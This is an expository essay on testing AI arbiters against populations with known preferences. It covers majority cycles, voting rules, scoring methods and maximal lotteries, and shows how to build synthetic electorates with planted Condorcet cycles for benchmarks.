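# Testing AI arbiters on populations whose preferences are known

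## Ballots, majorities and voting cycles

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how many people's preferences can combine into a group decision. One of its oldest results comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a group's majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's preferences are consistent. One majority may prefer a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a.

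The result now bears on artificial intelligence, because people can ask an AI system to speak or decide for a group. A language model may have to make one recommendation for users with different tastes, or combine the views of many voters. Training such models raises the same problem. Developers commonly show people two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a single score to their answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the people disagree, fitting the score goes beyond statistical estimation and becomes "a form of preference aggregation".

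An AI *arbiter* is a system that receives the preferences of a population, or a summary of them, and has to report or settle what the population prefers. One way to test an arbiter is to use a population whose preferences are all recorded, so that anyone can work out what its majorities want and compare that with the arbiter's answer. But what should testers require of the arbiter if those majorities are inconsistent?

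If majorities of a population prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, an arbiter that reports all three preferences is correct, even though the same answers from one person would seem confused. A consistent ranking would misdescribe that population. A good score therefore cannot simply reward consistency. It has to measure whether the arbiter reports the cycles that exist, omits them, or reports cycles that don't exist.

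### One hundred voters in three blocs

A small electorate is enough to show the problem. It has 100 voters and three options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | a | b | c |
| 33 | b | c | a |
| 32 | c | a | b |

This table is a *preference profile*, or profile for short, which lists every member's preferences over the same options. Grouping identical rankings removes only the voters' names, which don't affect any procedure that treats voters alike. Every voter here is consistent, in that whoever ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c, and the same holds for the rankings in the other two blocs.

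The *majority relation* records, for each pair of options, which one more people prefer, or that the two tie. The *margin* is the size of the lead. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, defines it by subtraction:

margin of x over y = (voters who prefer x to y) − (voters who prefer y to x)

The 35 voters who rank a, b, c and the 32 who rank c, a, b all prefer a to b, so a gets 67 votes and b gets the other 33, from the voters who rank b, c, a. The other two pairs can be compared the same way.

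| Majority preference | For | Against | Margin | Rankings on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 67 | 33 | 34 | a, b, c and c, a, b |
| b over c | 68 | 32 | 36 | a, b, c and b, c, a |
| c over a | 65 | 35 | 30 | b, c, a and c, a, b |

The majorities form a *cycle*, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, even though no individual voter has circular preferences. The cycle arises because each majority is a different coalition, with every bloc belonging to two of the three majorities and losing the remaining vote. None of these contests is close, so the cycle does not come from a few stray ballots.

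A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes. This electorate has none, since each option loses to at least one other by 30 votes or more, which makes the choice difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that many authors, including Condorcet, think a voting procedure should ignore any single voter whose preferences run in a circle, but a procedure can't ignore a whole electorate for the same reason.

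Taking the options two at a time and keeping the winner doesn't help either. If the first vote is between a and b, a wins but then loses to c. Likewise, a wins overall if the first vote is between b and c, and b wins overall if it is between c and a. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore picks the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) treats this dependence as one of the main reasons for wanting a group's preferences to form a ranking.

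A set of pairwise judgments is *incoherent* when it fits no single ranking, even one with ties. Three options give three pairs, and if no pair ties, there are eight possible patterns of judgment. Six match the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A cycle among three options, called a *circular triad*, is the smallest unit of incoherence. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that, for any number of options, a complete set of pairwise judgments fails to form a ranking exactly when it contains a cycle. Their definition of a cycle allows ties, as long as at least one preference in the cycle is strict.

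Suppose an arbiter must state the majority preference on each of the three pairs. The only fully correct set of answers is one of the two incoherent patterns. An arbiter that gives a ranking can get at most two pairs right. The ranking a, b, c goes against the 65 voters who prefer c to a, while b, c, a goes against 67 voters and c, a, b against 68. A test that gave marks for coherence would score all three of these wrong reports above the right one.

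### Four voting rules, and what they make of the cycle

Electorates must choose even when majority preferences form a cycle. A *voting rule* is a fixed procedure that turns a profile into a winner, a set of winners or a ranking. Four voting rules recur in work on language models.

*Plurality* counts only first choices, and the option with the most first choices wins. Here a has 35, b has 33 and c has 32, so a wins, although 65 of the 100 voters prefer c to a.

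The *Borda count* uses the whole ranking. With three options, a voter gives two points to the first choice, one to the second and none to the last:

- a: 2 × 35 + 0 × 33 + 1 × 32 = 102
- b: 1 × 35 + 2 × 33 + 0 × 32 = 101
- c: 0 × 35 + 1 × 33 + 2 × 32 = 97

Option a wins again, by one point. Adding up the votes each option receives in its pairwise contests gives the same totals (67 + 35 for a, for example), so Borda scores depend on the size of each majority as well as on which option wins it. If one voter in the largest bloc swapped a and b, b would win by 102 to 101, although the winner of each pairwise contest would stay the same.

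*Copeland's rule* gives an option one point for each pairwise victory and half a point for each pairwise tie. Every option in this electorate wins once and loses once, so all three tie. Of the four rules, only Copeland's gives an outcome that shows any sign of the cycle.

*Instant runoff* repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its ballots to the next option ranked on that ballot. Option c has the fewest, with 32, so it is removed. Its supporters all rank a next, so a beats b by 67 to 33.

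Three of the four rules elect a, and an argument by the mathematician Donald Saari supports treating a as the real winner despite the cycle. Saari holds that equal numbers of voters with the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b form a perfect symmetry, so their opinions should cancel. Removing 32 voters from each bloc on that principle leaves three voters who rank a, b, c and one who ranks b, c, a. Among those four, a beats both rivals, so the cycle disappears. However, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule which always elects a Condorcet winner, when there is one, can cancel such groups in this way, so anyone who thinks a Condorcet winner must win has to reject Saari's argument. Even if the argument is right about whom to elect, 65 voters still prefer c to a, so it may justify an arbiter in choosing a but not in stating that most people prefer a to c.

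Voting rules can also select different winners when there is no cycle. In *Voting Rules*, Procaccia and Singh (2026) give a profile of 100 voters and five options in which plurality elects a, Borda elects b, instant runoff elects d, and c is the Condorcet winner. The majorities in that profile consistently rank the options c, b, d, e, a. Majority cycles and disagreement about which rule should represent a population are therefore separate problems, and either can occur without the other.

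Developers do not always choose a voting rule deliberately. In the usual method of training on human comparisons, the developer gives each response a score, fitted so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem about the idealised case in which the true preference shares are known for every pair and each response can take any score. In that case, the fitted scores rank the responses in their Borda order. If the developer first reduces each pair to its majority label, as many do, the procedure becomes Copeland's rule. For a population like the three blocs, this step looks like data cleaning but would turn a narrow win for *a* into a three-way tie.

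### Why no rule removes the difficulty for free

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about procedures that turn every possible combination of voters' rankings of three or more options into a group preference. Arrow's theorem says that no such procedure can meet all four of these conditions: the group preference is always a ranking (ties allowed); if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group; the group's preference between two options depends only on how voters compare those two; and no voter is a dictator, someone whose every strict preference becomes the group's.

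Pairwise majority voting meets all of these conditions except the demand for a ranking, which it fails with the three blocs. Borda always produces a ranking, but its order of two options can depend on where voters place a third. Suppose six of the 35 voters who rank a, b, c move b to last place. Option b falls to 95 points and c rises to 103, while a stays on 102. Borda now ranks c above a, although no voter has changed their order of a and c. A defender of Borda can reasonably reply that b's place in people's rankings is relevant information and that the mistake is to discard it. Others can dispute that judgment, and an arbiter that returns a ranking for a cyclic population relies on this judgment or a similar one.

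### The layout of the test

Testing an arbiter on a known population requires a profile, a prompt that presents the profile and sets a task, the arbiter's answers, and an answer key. A program computes the key from the profile, so no human has to judge whether an answer sounds fair. With the three blocs, the prompt might give the table of rankings and ask which option most voters prefer in each pair. The key is then a over b, b over c, and c over a. If the prompt asks for the Borda winner, the key is a.

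No published benchmark appears to score arbiters on the incoherence they keep, hide or invent, but the components for one exist. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design, though it is about a single voter rather than an arbiter. The model receives its own true ranking, everyone else's ballots and a voting rule, and it returns a ballot. A program called an oracle then tries every ballot the model could have cast and identifies any that would have given the model a better result than an honest vote. The design has 600 elections, which would yield 9,600 responses with four models and four prompt styles. The paper reports baselines computed by the oracle but no results for actual models, so it is evidence only that such a test is feasible.

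Two of the benchmark's choices would also work well in a test of arbiters. It counts unreadable answers separately, so formatting failures are not mistaken for judgments. More important, it distinguishes missing a beneficial manipulation from attempting one when none could help, and calculates each error rate only over the elections where that error is possible. A test of arbiters needs to make the same distinction between overlooking a cycle and making one up, which a single accuracy figure would combine. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) also uses known preferences, showing the model two users' complete ratings in cases where two rules pick different winners.

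Most benchmarks are quite different. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, accepts only questions with "specific, unambiguous answers accepted by domain experts" and bars subjective interpretations. That is sensible for an exam in chemistry or Hebrew grammar, where disagreement about the answer suggests a bad question. An arbiter, however, has to be tested on cases where people disagree. These cases still have exact answers, but the answers depend on both the preference profile and the task. The same 100 ballots yield a cycle when the task is to report majorities, option *a* when it is to apply Borda, and a three-way tie when it is to apply Copeland. The cycle is a correct answer even though it is incoherent as a ranking, which no ordinary exam question would allow.

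Some related tests assess how models handle disagreement without considering majorities. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey 70 works on how models should represent people who differ. They sort the aims into covering the range of views, following a stated perspective faithfully, and matching the shares in which a population gives each answer. A model could match those shares without detecting the cycle. If the 33 voters who rank b, c, a ranked b, a, c instead, the first choices would still be 35, 33 and 32, so a model that reproduced those shares would score perfectly on either electorate. But a would then beat b by 67 to 33 and c by 68 to 32, and b would beat c by 68 to 32, so there would be no cycle. The test has to start from complete preferences because the two populations differ only in the lower places on their ballots.

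## What it means for an arbiter to be faithful

An arbiter's *fidelity* is the agreement between its output and what the profile implies for the given task. The definition includes the task because the same ballots imply different answers to different requests. A tester could ask for the majority preference on each pair of options, a ranking of all the options, a single choice, or a lottery, which gives each option a probability of being picked. Only the pair-by-pair report can reproduce a cycle in the majority preferences.

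### Reporting, ranking and choosing

A faithful pairwise report gets every pair right, whether or not the answers are consistent with one another. The Encyclopedia of Complexity and Systems Science's *Social Choice Theory* allows for inconsistency in its definition of aggregation rules, whose collective preferences "may or may not inherit the properties of those attributed to individuals".

If the prompt asks what the group prefers, rather than what most of its members prefer, the tester needs a reason to treat the majority view as the answer. Kenneth May gave one in 1952. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, he proved that majority rule is the only procedure for two options that handles every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats the options alike and responds to changes of mind. The last condition means that a voter's switch to an option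 never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour. The theorem covers one pair at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that the answers for several pairs will form a ranking.

A ranking can match every majority only if the majorities form a ranking themselves. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) calls a procedure *majority-consistent* if it returns that ranking whenever it exists. When the majorities form a cycle, the condition allows any answer. For the three blocs, it allows c, b, a, which contradicts two of the three majorities, as well as a, b, c, which contradicts one. The tester therefore has to specify a rule for marking rankings when the majorities form a cycle.

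One common candidate is the *Kemeny rule*, which selects the ranking that agrees with the largest number of individual pairwise votes. For the three blocs, the leading totals are:

- a, b, c: 67 + 68 + 35 = 170
- b, c, a: 68 + 65 + 33 = 166
- c, a, b: 65 + 67 + 32 = 164

No other ranking gets more than 136, so the Kemeny ranking is a, b, c. It goes against the majority who prefer c to a, the smallest of the three majorities.

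Asking for "the ranking closest to the majorities" isn't enough, because closeness can be measured in more than one way. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives a four-item example in which one order agrees with five of the six pairwise preferences and another agrees with only four. The paper's measure weights each preference by its strength, and on it the first order scores 11 and the second 39, because the second gives up two weak preferences to keep a strong one. Both orders are defensible summaries of the same cyclic evidence, but an answer key can contain only one of them.

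A single choice cannot be cyclic, but judging whether it is faithful also requires a rule for combining people's preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people with favourite colours. Three of them rank blue, red, green, and the other two rank red, green, blue. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. A small language model trained on simulated comparisons from this population, using the standard method of fitting scores, came to answer red almost every time. That answer is faithful if the model was asked for the Borda winner, but not if it was asked for the majority's favourite.

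Cycles can return when an arbiter chooses repeatedly from different menus. An arbiter that follows the three blocs' majorities picks a from the menu of a and b, b from the menu of b and c, and c from the menu of a and c. If it picks a when all three are available, removing b changes its choice to c, even though it had not chosen b. This follows from the ballots, though it would look like a mistake in one person. A tester who wants consistent choices across menus can require them, for example by telling the arbiter to take the highest available option in the Kemeny ranking. The arbiter then has to choose a over c, although 65 voters prefer c.

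### Why scores erase cycles

Many AI systems compare options by giving each one a score. An arbiter that works this way must erase every cycle, however good its information. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, define a set of scores as capturing a population's preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one option to another, that option has the higher score. For the three blocs, this would require:

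score(a) > score(b) > score(c) > score(a)

No numbers satisfy that chain. The paper also proves the converse, that suitable scores always exist if there are no cycles and no ties. In that case the majorities rank the options, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will work.

The definition concerns only the order of the scores, so neither a better formula for turning scores into predicted votes nor more training data would help. Liu, Long and colleagues also show that if at least three people rank the options at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of options grows. People do not rank at random, so this result can't be used to estimate how often real populations are cyclic. But a language model can give a huge number of different responses to one prompt, and many combinations of those responses could form cycles.

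Scores also don't show the majority that lost. Halpern and colleagues similarly object that the scoring models developers train on human comparisons fix trade-offs between people's values while obscuring how the conflict was resolved.

### Choosing by lottery

An arbiter can also respond to a cycle by drawing lots. The best-studied way to set the odds is the *maximal lottery*, which *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains as the solution to a game. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option the majority prefers receives the margin of that majority from the other. A maximal lottery is a way of picking at random that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

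The three blocs give margins of 34 for a over b, 36 for b over c and 30 for c over a. Write p(a), p(b) and p(c) for the probabilities in the lottery. Its average winnings against an opponent who always names the same option are:

- against a: 30 × p(c) − 34 × p(b)
- against b: 34 × p(a) − 36 × p(c)
- against c: 36 × p(b) − 30 × p(a)

None of these can be negative, so no option can have a probability of zero. For instance, if p(a) were zero, the second line would require p(c) to be zero, and the first would then require p(b) to be zero too. The lottery must also break even against a copy of itself, so if one line were positive, another would have to be negative. All three lines therefore equal zero. Since the probabilities add up to one, the solution is 36% for a, 30% for b and 34% for c.

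Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so c has better odds than b even though c comes last in the Borda count and is eliminated first in an instant runoff.

A theorem in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) gives a reason to accept these odds rather than, say, an equal chance for each option. Among lottery rules whose probabilities are rational numbers, only maximal lotteries meet three conditions. First, a lottery that is acceptable for two separate electorates must remain acceptable when they merge. Second, adding copies of an option must not change the odds of the others. Third, an option that loses to no rival must always be an acceptable outcome.

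Some evidence suggests that a language model can learn to behave this way. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a two-billion-parameter model on comparisons from three equal groups whose rankings of three colours formed a cycle. With the score-based method, the model named green every time, an arbitrary choice. With a method that approximates maximal lotteries, it named each colour about a third of the time. The experiment used one fixed prompt and three one-word answers, so it tests the theory only in the simplest case.

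A lottery carries less information about cycles than a pairwise report does. One draw can't show whether there is a cycle, because an arbiter that answers "a" could have drawn it at random or found a clear winner. Even the full set of probabilities may not show a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, a maximal lottery gives one option probability 1 exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If every voter in the three blocs ranked a new option d first, the lottery would pick d every time, and its probabilities would not show the cycle among a, b and c.

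Khalaf and colleagues also warn that small shifts in a population can greatly change the probabilities in a maximal lottery. Suppose that, in the three-bloc example, voters who rank c, a, b switch one at a time to a, c, b. After 14 switches, c still beats a by 51 votes to 49, and a's probability is 50%. After two more, a beats both rivals and its probability is 100%. A tester who compares an arbiter's probabilities with the correct ones would therefore count a misreading of two ballots near this threshold as a huge error.

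### The argument for matching the population

The argument for scoring arbiters against a population's own cycles is that the majority relation is a fact about the profile, and an arbiter asked to report it makes an error whenever it changes that relation, whether by removing a cycle or adding one. If both premises are true, a report isn't better just because it has fewer cycles.

Anyone with the ballots can check the first premise by counting them. A cycle doesn't have to mean the voters are confused, since every voter in the three blocs has consistent preferences.

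A more philosophical worry is that groups don't have preferences, so there is nothing to report. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), a response to Arrow, the economist James Buchanan attacked the ideal of collective rationality, arguing that only individuals have values and pursue ends. In a later chapter, Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, he and Gordon Tullock insist that anyone who uses the word "rationality" should first specify which decision-making unit they mean. If Buchanan is right, testers should be careful about saying that an electorate "wants" something. But 65 of the 100 voters do prefer c to a, and the premise requires only that. Buchanan's view even makes cycles easier to accept, since it gives no reason to expect a group to be rational.

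The second premise follows from what it means to report something. Under it, wrongly removing a cycle and wrongly adding one count equally as errors. The original three blocs produce a cycle, while in the earlier variant 33 voters rank b, a, c, and a is the Condorcet winner. An arbiter that reports a over c for the original electorate removes a cycle, and one that reports c over a for the altered electorate adds a cycle, but each gets exactly one pair wrong.

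These errors may have different consequences. Someone who isn't told about the first electorate's cycle will think that a has no serious rival, while someone who is told of a false cycle in the second will think a real winner is beatable. A tester might have good reason to penalise one error more heavily, depending on how people will use the answers, but both still count as errors.

A faithfulness score has to compare each of the arbiter's judgments with the population's preference between the same two options. An arbiter that ignored the ballots and always listed the options alphabetically would get full marks on a test of coherence. Comparing the number of cycles doesn't work either. If the population prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, an arbiter that reverses all three preferences still reports one cycle, but every one of its answers is wrong.

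### Should an arbiter repair cycles?

People usually turn to an arbiter to settle a dispute. An arbiter that replies "a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a" doesn't settle it, so giving that arbiter full marks may seem unreasonable.

This is a good objection to using pairwise reports as the only test, but it doesn't apply to scoring each answer against the task and rule in the prompt. An arbiter asked for a Kemeny ranking fails if it returns a cycle, and one asked for the majority on each pair fails if it returns a ranking instead. An arbiter can also do both in one answer, by stating the three majorities and then explaining that the Kemeny rule puts a first.

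Some researchers go further and treat cycles as noise. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PGED (Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise), a method for combining the verdicts of several language models acting as judges. It adds up the judges' verdicts on each pair of answers, then deletes preferences until no cycle remains, trying to delete as little total weight as possible. Applied to the three blocs, it would delete the preference for c over a and return the ranking a, b, c.

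Deleting cycles is sensible for the method's intended use. In an earlier version of the work, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, compare ten answers to each of a set of problems. Its verdicts contained cycles for 64% of the programming problems and 38% of the mathematics problems. A program either works or it doesn't, so any cycle in judgments of correctness must contain a mistake. When the researchers combined three small judges to select answers on five benchmarks, deleting the cycles raised the average score modestly, from 54.87 to 56.05, with gains on every benchmark.

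They also prove a theorem about when the method works, assuming that there is one true set of preferences without cycles and that each judge's verdicts are random distortions of it. If a judge reverses each true preference with a probability below one half, the chance of failing to recover those preferences shrinks exponentially with the number of judges.

The three blocs don't fit that assumption. Any ranking taken as the truth includes a pair that at least 65 of the 100 voters put in the opposite order, so the rate of reversal for that pair is well above half. Random errors should also average out in a larger electorate, but copying every ballot a thousand times would leave this cycle unchanged.

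Whether to delete a cycle depends on what the votes are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates procedural arguments for majority rule, such as May's, from epistemic ones, which treat votes as evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the voters. If the voters are engineers judging which of three bridges is strongest, a cycle means that some majority is mistaken, and deleting the weakest link is a reasonable way to guess the truth. If the voters are residents saying which bridge they would like to look at, there may be no mistake to correct. Hu and colleagues infer from their results that noise caused most of the cycles they observed. This is plausible for their judges, but four of their five benchmarks have questions with right answers, so the gains on those four are weak evidence about people who want different things.

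### Strength of preference

A majority vote doesn't measure how much each person cares. Suppose the 65 voters who prefer c to a would each rate c one point higher on a ten-point scale, while the other 35 would each rate a five points higher. The total advantage is 65 points for c and 175 for a. An arbiter that reports only the majority for c seems to miss something important.

Amartya Sen has argued that rankings alone contain too little information to judge what is best for a society. Buchanan and Tullock point out in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter on Econlib, that a minority with strong feelings can sometimes get its way by trading votes on other issues, so real legislatures do respond to intensity.

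The objection doesn't rule out using majorities as the answer key for a question about majorities, though it may well show that they are a poor guide to what a group should do. If intensity matters to the decision, the tester can record ratings as well as rankings and ask for the option with the highest total. An arbiter that has only rankings and overturns the majority for c because a's supporters "feel more strongly" has made that information up. The margin doesn't measure intensity either, because a lead of 30 votes means only that 30 more people are on one side, and all of them could be nearly indifferent.

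### Exploiting a cycle

Someone whose own preferences run in a circle can lose money. Suppose they prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and will pay a small fee to swap an option for one they prefer. Starting with b, they pay to swap it for a, then a for c, then c for b. They end up with b again, minus three fees. Philosophers call this a money pump, and a trader could use it on an arbiter that makes swaps for the three blocs by majority preference. Hu and colleagues have a related practical concern, that contradictory preferences in training data make learning unstable.

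The danger comes from acting on the pairwise answers one after another. Reporting that 65 voters prefer c to a doesn't commit anyone to a trade. An arbiter that can make trades does need protection, and the simplest kind is a rule that has it choose one option and keep it. Testers can then grade its choices against that rule. The pairwise report would still be useful to the voters, because whichever option the arbiter keeps, there is another option that at least 65 of them prefer.

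## Synthetic electorates with planted cycles

To test whether an arbiter reports cycles, a tester needs electorates that contain them. Most random electorates have no cycle, and the cycles that do appear tend to be weak. The tester can instead *plant* a cycle by choosing the majorities first and then building ballots that produce them.

### How often random ballots form a cycle

The simplest model of random voting is *impartial culture*, in which each voter picks a ranking independently and every ranking is equally likely. Three options have six possible rankings, so three voters can fill in their ballots in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways.

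Only 12 of those produce a cycle. Each majority in a cycle needs at least two votes, so the three majorities need at least six in total. No ranking can agree with more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so each voter must agree with exactly two and disagree on a different pair from the other voters. For the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, one voter must rank a, b, c, another b, c, a and another c, a, b. Three voters can divide those rankings in six ways, and the opposite cycle allows six more.

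That is 5.6% of the profiles. The share rises as voters join, but it levels off at about 8.8%. Adding options makes more difference, as these figures from Harrison-Trainor for very large electorates show:

| Options | No Condorcet winner | At least one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 47.3% |

The last column is higher from four options on because an electorate can have a Condorcet winner and still have a cycle among the other options. With ten options, 49% of random electorates have no Condorcet winner. For a fixed number of voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of options grows. With three voters, it is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of options, according to *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025).

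A tester who draws random profiles and keeps the cyclic ones will usually get cycles with narrow margins, because margins in a random electorate are usually about the square root of the number of voters. With 10,000 voters, a typical lead is around 100 votes, or 1%, so an arbiter that misses the cycle may only have miscounted. Strongly cyclic patterns are also very rare. Harrison-Trainor estimates that the five-option pattern in which every option wins two contests and loses two appears in about 0.14% of large random electorates.

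### McGarvey's construction

Any pattern of majorities, however cyclic, can come from voters who each have a consistent ranking. McGarvey proved this in 1953, as Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan recount in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), and the proof doubles as a recipe. For every majority that the tester wants, say x over y, it adds two ballots:

1. One ballot ranks x first and y second, then lists the remaining options in any order.
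2. The other ballot lists those remaining options in the reverse order, then puts x and y at the end, with x still above y.

Both ballots rank x above y, which gives x a margin of 2 over y. Every other margin stays at 0 because the ballots cancel out. The first ballot ranks x and y above all the remaining options and the second ranks them below, and the two ballots list the remaining options in opposite orders.

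Suppose a tester wants four options in which a, b and c form a cycle and d beats all three. There are six pairs, so the recipe needs 12 ballots:

| Wanted majority | First ballot | Second ballot |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | a, b, c, d | d, c, a, b |
| b over c | b, c, a, d | d, a, b, c |
| c over a | c, a, b, d | d, b, c, a |
| d over a | d, a, b, c | c, b, d, a |
| d over b | d, b, a, c | c, a, d, b |
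| d over c | d, c, a, b | b, a, d, c |

Each intended majority wins by 7 votes to 5, because the two ballots in its own row support it and the other ten split evenly.

*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) gives another construction. It starts with one copy of every possible ranking, so that all pairs tie. For each pair where x should beat y, it then swaps the top two options on every ballot that begins with y, x. With four options, this takes 24 ballots and each majority is 14 to 10, the same proportion as before. A tester can use both constructions to present the same majorities through different sets of ballots.

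### Choosing the margins

Each copy of one of McGarvey's ballot pairs raises the corresponding margin by 2. The three-bloc electorate, with margins of 34, 36 and 30, can therefore be built from 17, 18 and 15 copies of the three pairs. Together these contain 35 ballots ranking a > b > c, 33 ranking b > c > a and 32 ranking c > a > b, which is the original profile.

To produce odd margins, the tester starts with a single ballot, which sets every margin to 1 in one direction or the other, and then adjusts each pair in steps of 2. If every voter ranks all the options without ties, the margins are either all odd or all even, because each voter changes every margin by exactly 1. *Split Cycle* (2020) states a theorem by Bernard Debord that any set of margins can arise from such ballots if all of them are odd or all of them are even, counting a tie as a margin of 0.

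The theorem doesn't limit the number of voters, however, and the basic recipe gives narrow majorities when there are many options. With ten options, it needs 90 ballots, and every majority is 46 to 44. The recipe also can't make a preference unanimous. *The River Method* (2025) includes examples in which every voter must prefer one option to another, so it supplies those profiles individually. If one option must beat all the others unanimously, the tester can build the cycle first and then put that option at the top of every ballot.

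In a three-option cycle, the three majorities can't all exceed two-thirds, because each ballot agrees with at most two of the three preferences. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan report a result by Shepardson and Tovey that, with up to seven options and no tied pairs, any pattern of majority preferences that contains a cycle can reach two-thirds support on every pair.

Three ballots can produce any pattern of pairwise majorities without ties, including cycles, on up to seven options, and copying each ballot 33 times gives 99 voters with majorities of at least 66 to 33. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan also show that five voters can produce every such pattern on up to 12 options, where McGarvey's method would take 132 ballots, but that five voters cannot produce some patterns on 22 options. These small profiles are useful when a long list of ballots would make the task hard, but finding them takes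 a computer search. A compromise is possible because the number of voters never has to exceed the number of options by more than two, according to a proof by Stearns cited in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026).

Varying the smallest margin in a planted cycle can help show why an arbiter misses the cycle. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) defends a voting rule that finds the weakest win in each cycle and then discards all of those wins. An arbiter biased toward tidy rankings may similarly drop the narrowest majority. If it reports a cycle whose smallest margin is 30 votes but misses one whose smallest margin is 2, it probably has trouble counting. If it misses both equally often, it is more likely to be forcing the answers into a ranking.

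Testers can also shrink a majority's share of the vote without changing any margin, by adding pairs of voters whose rankings are exact opposites. Fifty such pairs turn the 67–33 majority for a over b into 117–83. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) discuss the principle that opposite ballots should cancel in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*. Plurality and instant runoff violate this principle. Adding three voters who rank b, a, c and three who rank c, a, b to the three blocs doesn't change any margin, but it changes the plurality winner from a to b, because b now has 36 first choices while a and c have 35 each.

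### Where to put the cycle

With four options and no ties, there are only four kinds of majority pattern. Harrison-Trainor gives their frequencies in large random electorates:

| Majority pattern | Frequency |
|---|---|
| A ranking of all four options | 74.0% |
| A Condorcet winner above a three-option cycle | 8.5% |
| A three-option cycle above an option that loses to all three | 8.5% |
| A cycle through all four options | 9.0% |

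Planting lets the tester use each pattern equally often, which is important because they expose different mistakes.

In the worked example, the cycle sits below the Condorcet winner d. An arbiter can correctly name d as the winner without noticing the cycle, so only a question about the other pairs will reveal whether it hides the cycle. An arbiter that has learned to associate cycles with the absence of a winner may instead notice the cycle and wrongly conclude that nobody wins.

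Reversing the three majorities that involve d moves the cycle to the top, so there is no Condorcet winner. Any arbiter output that names one option as beating all the others is then fabricated.

Longer cycles test whether an arbiter can follow a chain of comparisons. If no pairs tie, every four-option cycle contains three-option cycles, so an arbiter can detect the incoherence by looking at three options at a time. To prevent this, the tester can make majorities prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, and leave a tied with c and b tied with d. McGarvey's recipe then needs only eight ballots. The tester can control the number of cycles just as easily. With six options, for example, a, b and c can form one cycle and d, e and f another, with every option in the first cycle beating every option in the second.

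Each cyclic profile should also have an acyclic twin, so that the test can catch arbiters that report cycles where none exist. In the worked example, replacing the two ballots for c over a with two for a over c makes the majorities rank the options d, a, b, c. The other ten ballots and the other five margins don't change. An arbiter that reports a cycle for both profiles hasn't shown that it can detect cycles.

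### Making the ballots more realistic

McGarvey's ballots can set majorities precisely, but they don't resemble how people vote, because half of them are close to the reverse of the other half. Researchers who simulate elections have developed several models that produce more varied or more lifelike ballots. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2024) surveys how 163 conference papers used these models.

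Impartial culture is the most common model, even though researchers widely agree that it is unrealistic. Of the papers in which voters rank the options, 54.6% used it and 16.2% used no other model. Boehmer and colleagues accept it as a common baseline but find it worrying that some papers use it alone.

The *Mallows model* starts with a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it. Its dispersion parameter, φ, runs from 0 to 1, and the probability of a ranking is proportional to φ raised to the number of pairs on which it disagrees with the central one. If φ is 0.2, a ranking that reverses one pair is a fifth as likely as the central ranking. When φ is 0, everyone votes the same way, and when φ is 1, the model becomes impartial culture.

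The same φ produces much more agreement among voters when there are more options. The guide therefore recommends a rescaled version, norm-φ, which sets the expected number of disagreements with the central ranking as a share of the number expected from random ballots. A tester who varies the number of options needs this correction, or differences in the level of agreement will look like effects of the number of options.

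The *urn model* makes voters imitate one another. An urn starts with one copy of every ranking. Each voter draws a ranking, records it and returns it with extra copies, so later voters are more likely to draw the same ranking. With no extra copies, this model is also equivalent to impartial culture.

In *Euclidean models*, voters and options are points in a space, and each voter prefers closer options to more distant ones. If all the points lie on a single line, preferences are single-peaked, which rules out majority cycles. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations of a spatial model with 15 voters. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of the electorates with three options and in 59% of those with fifty.

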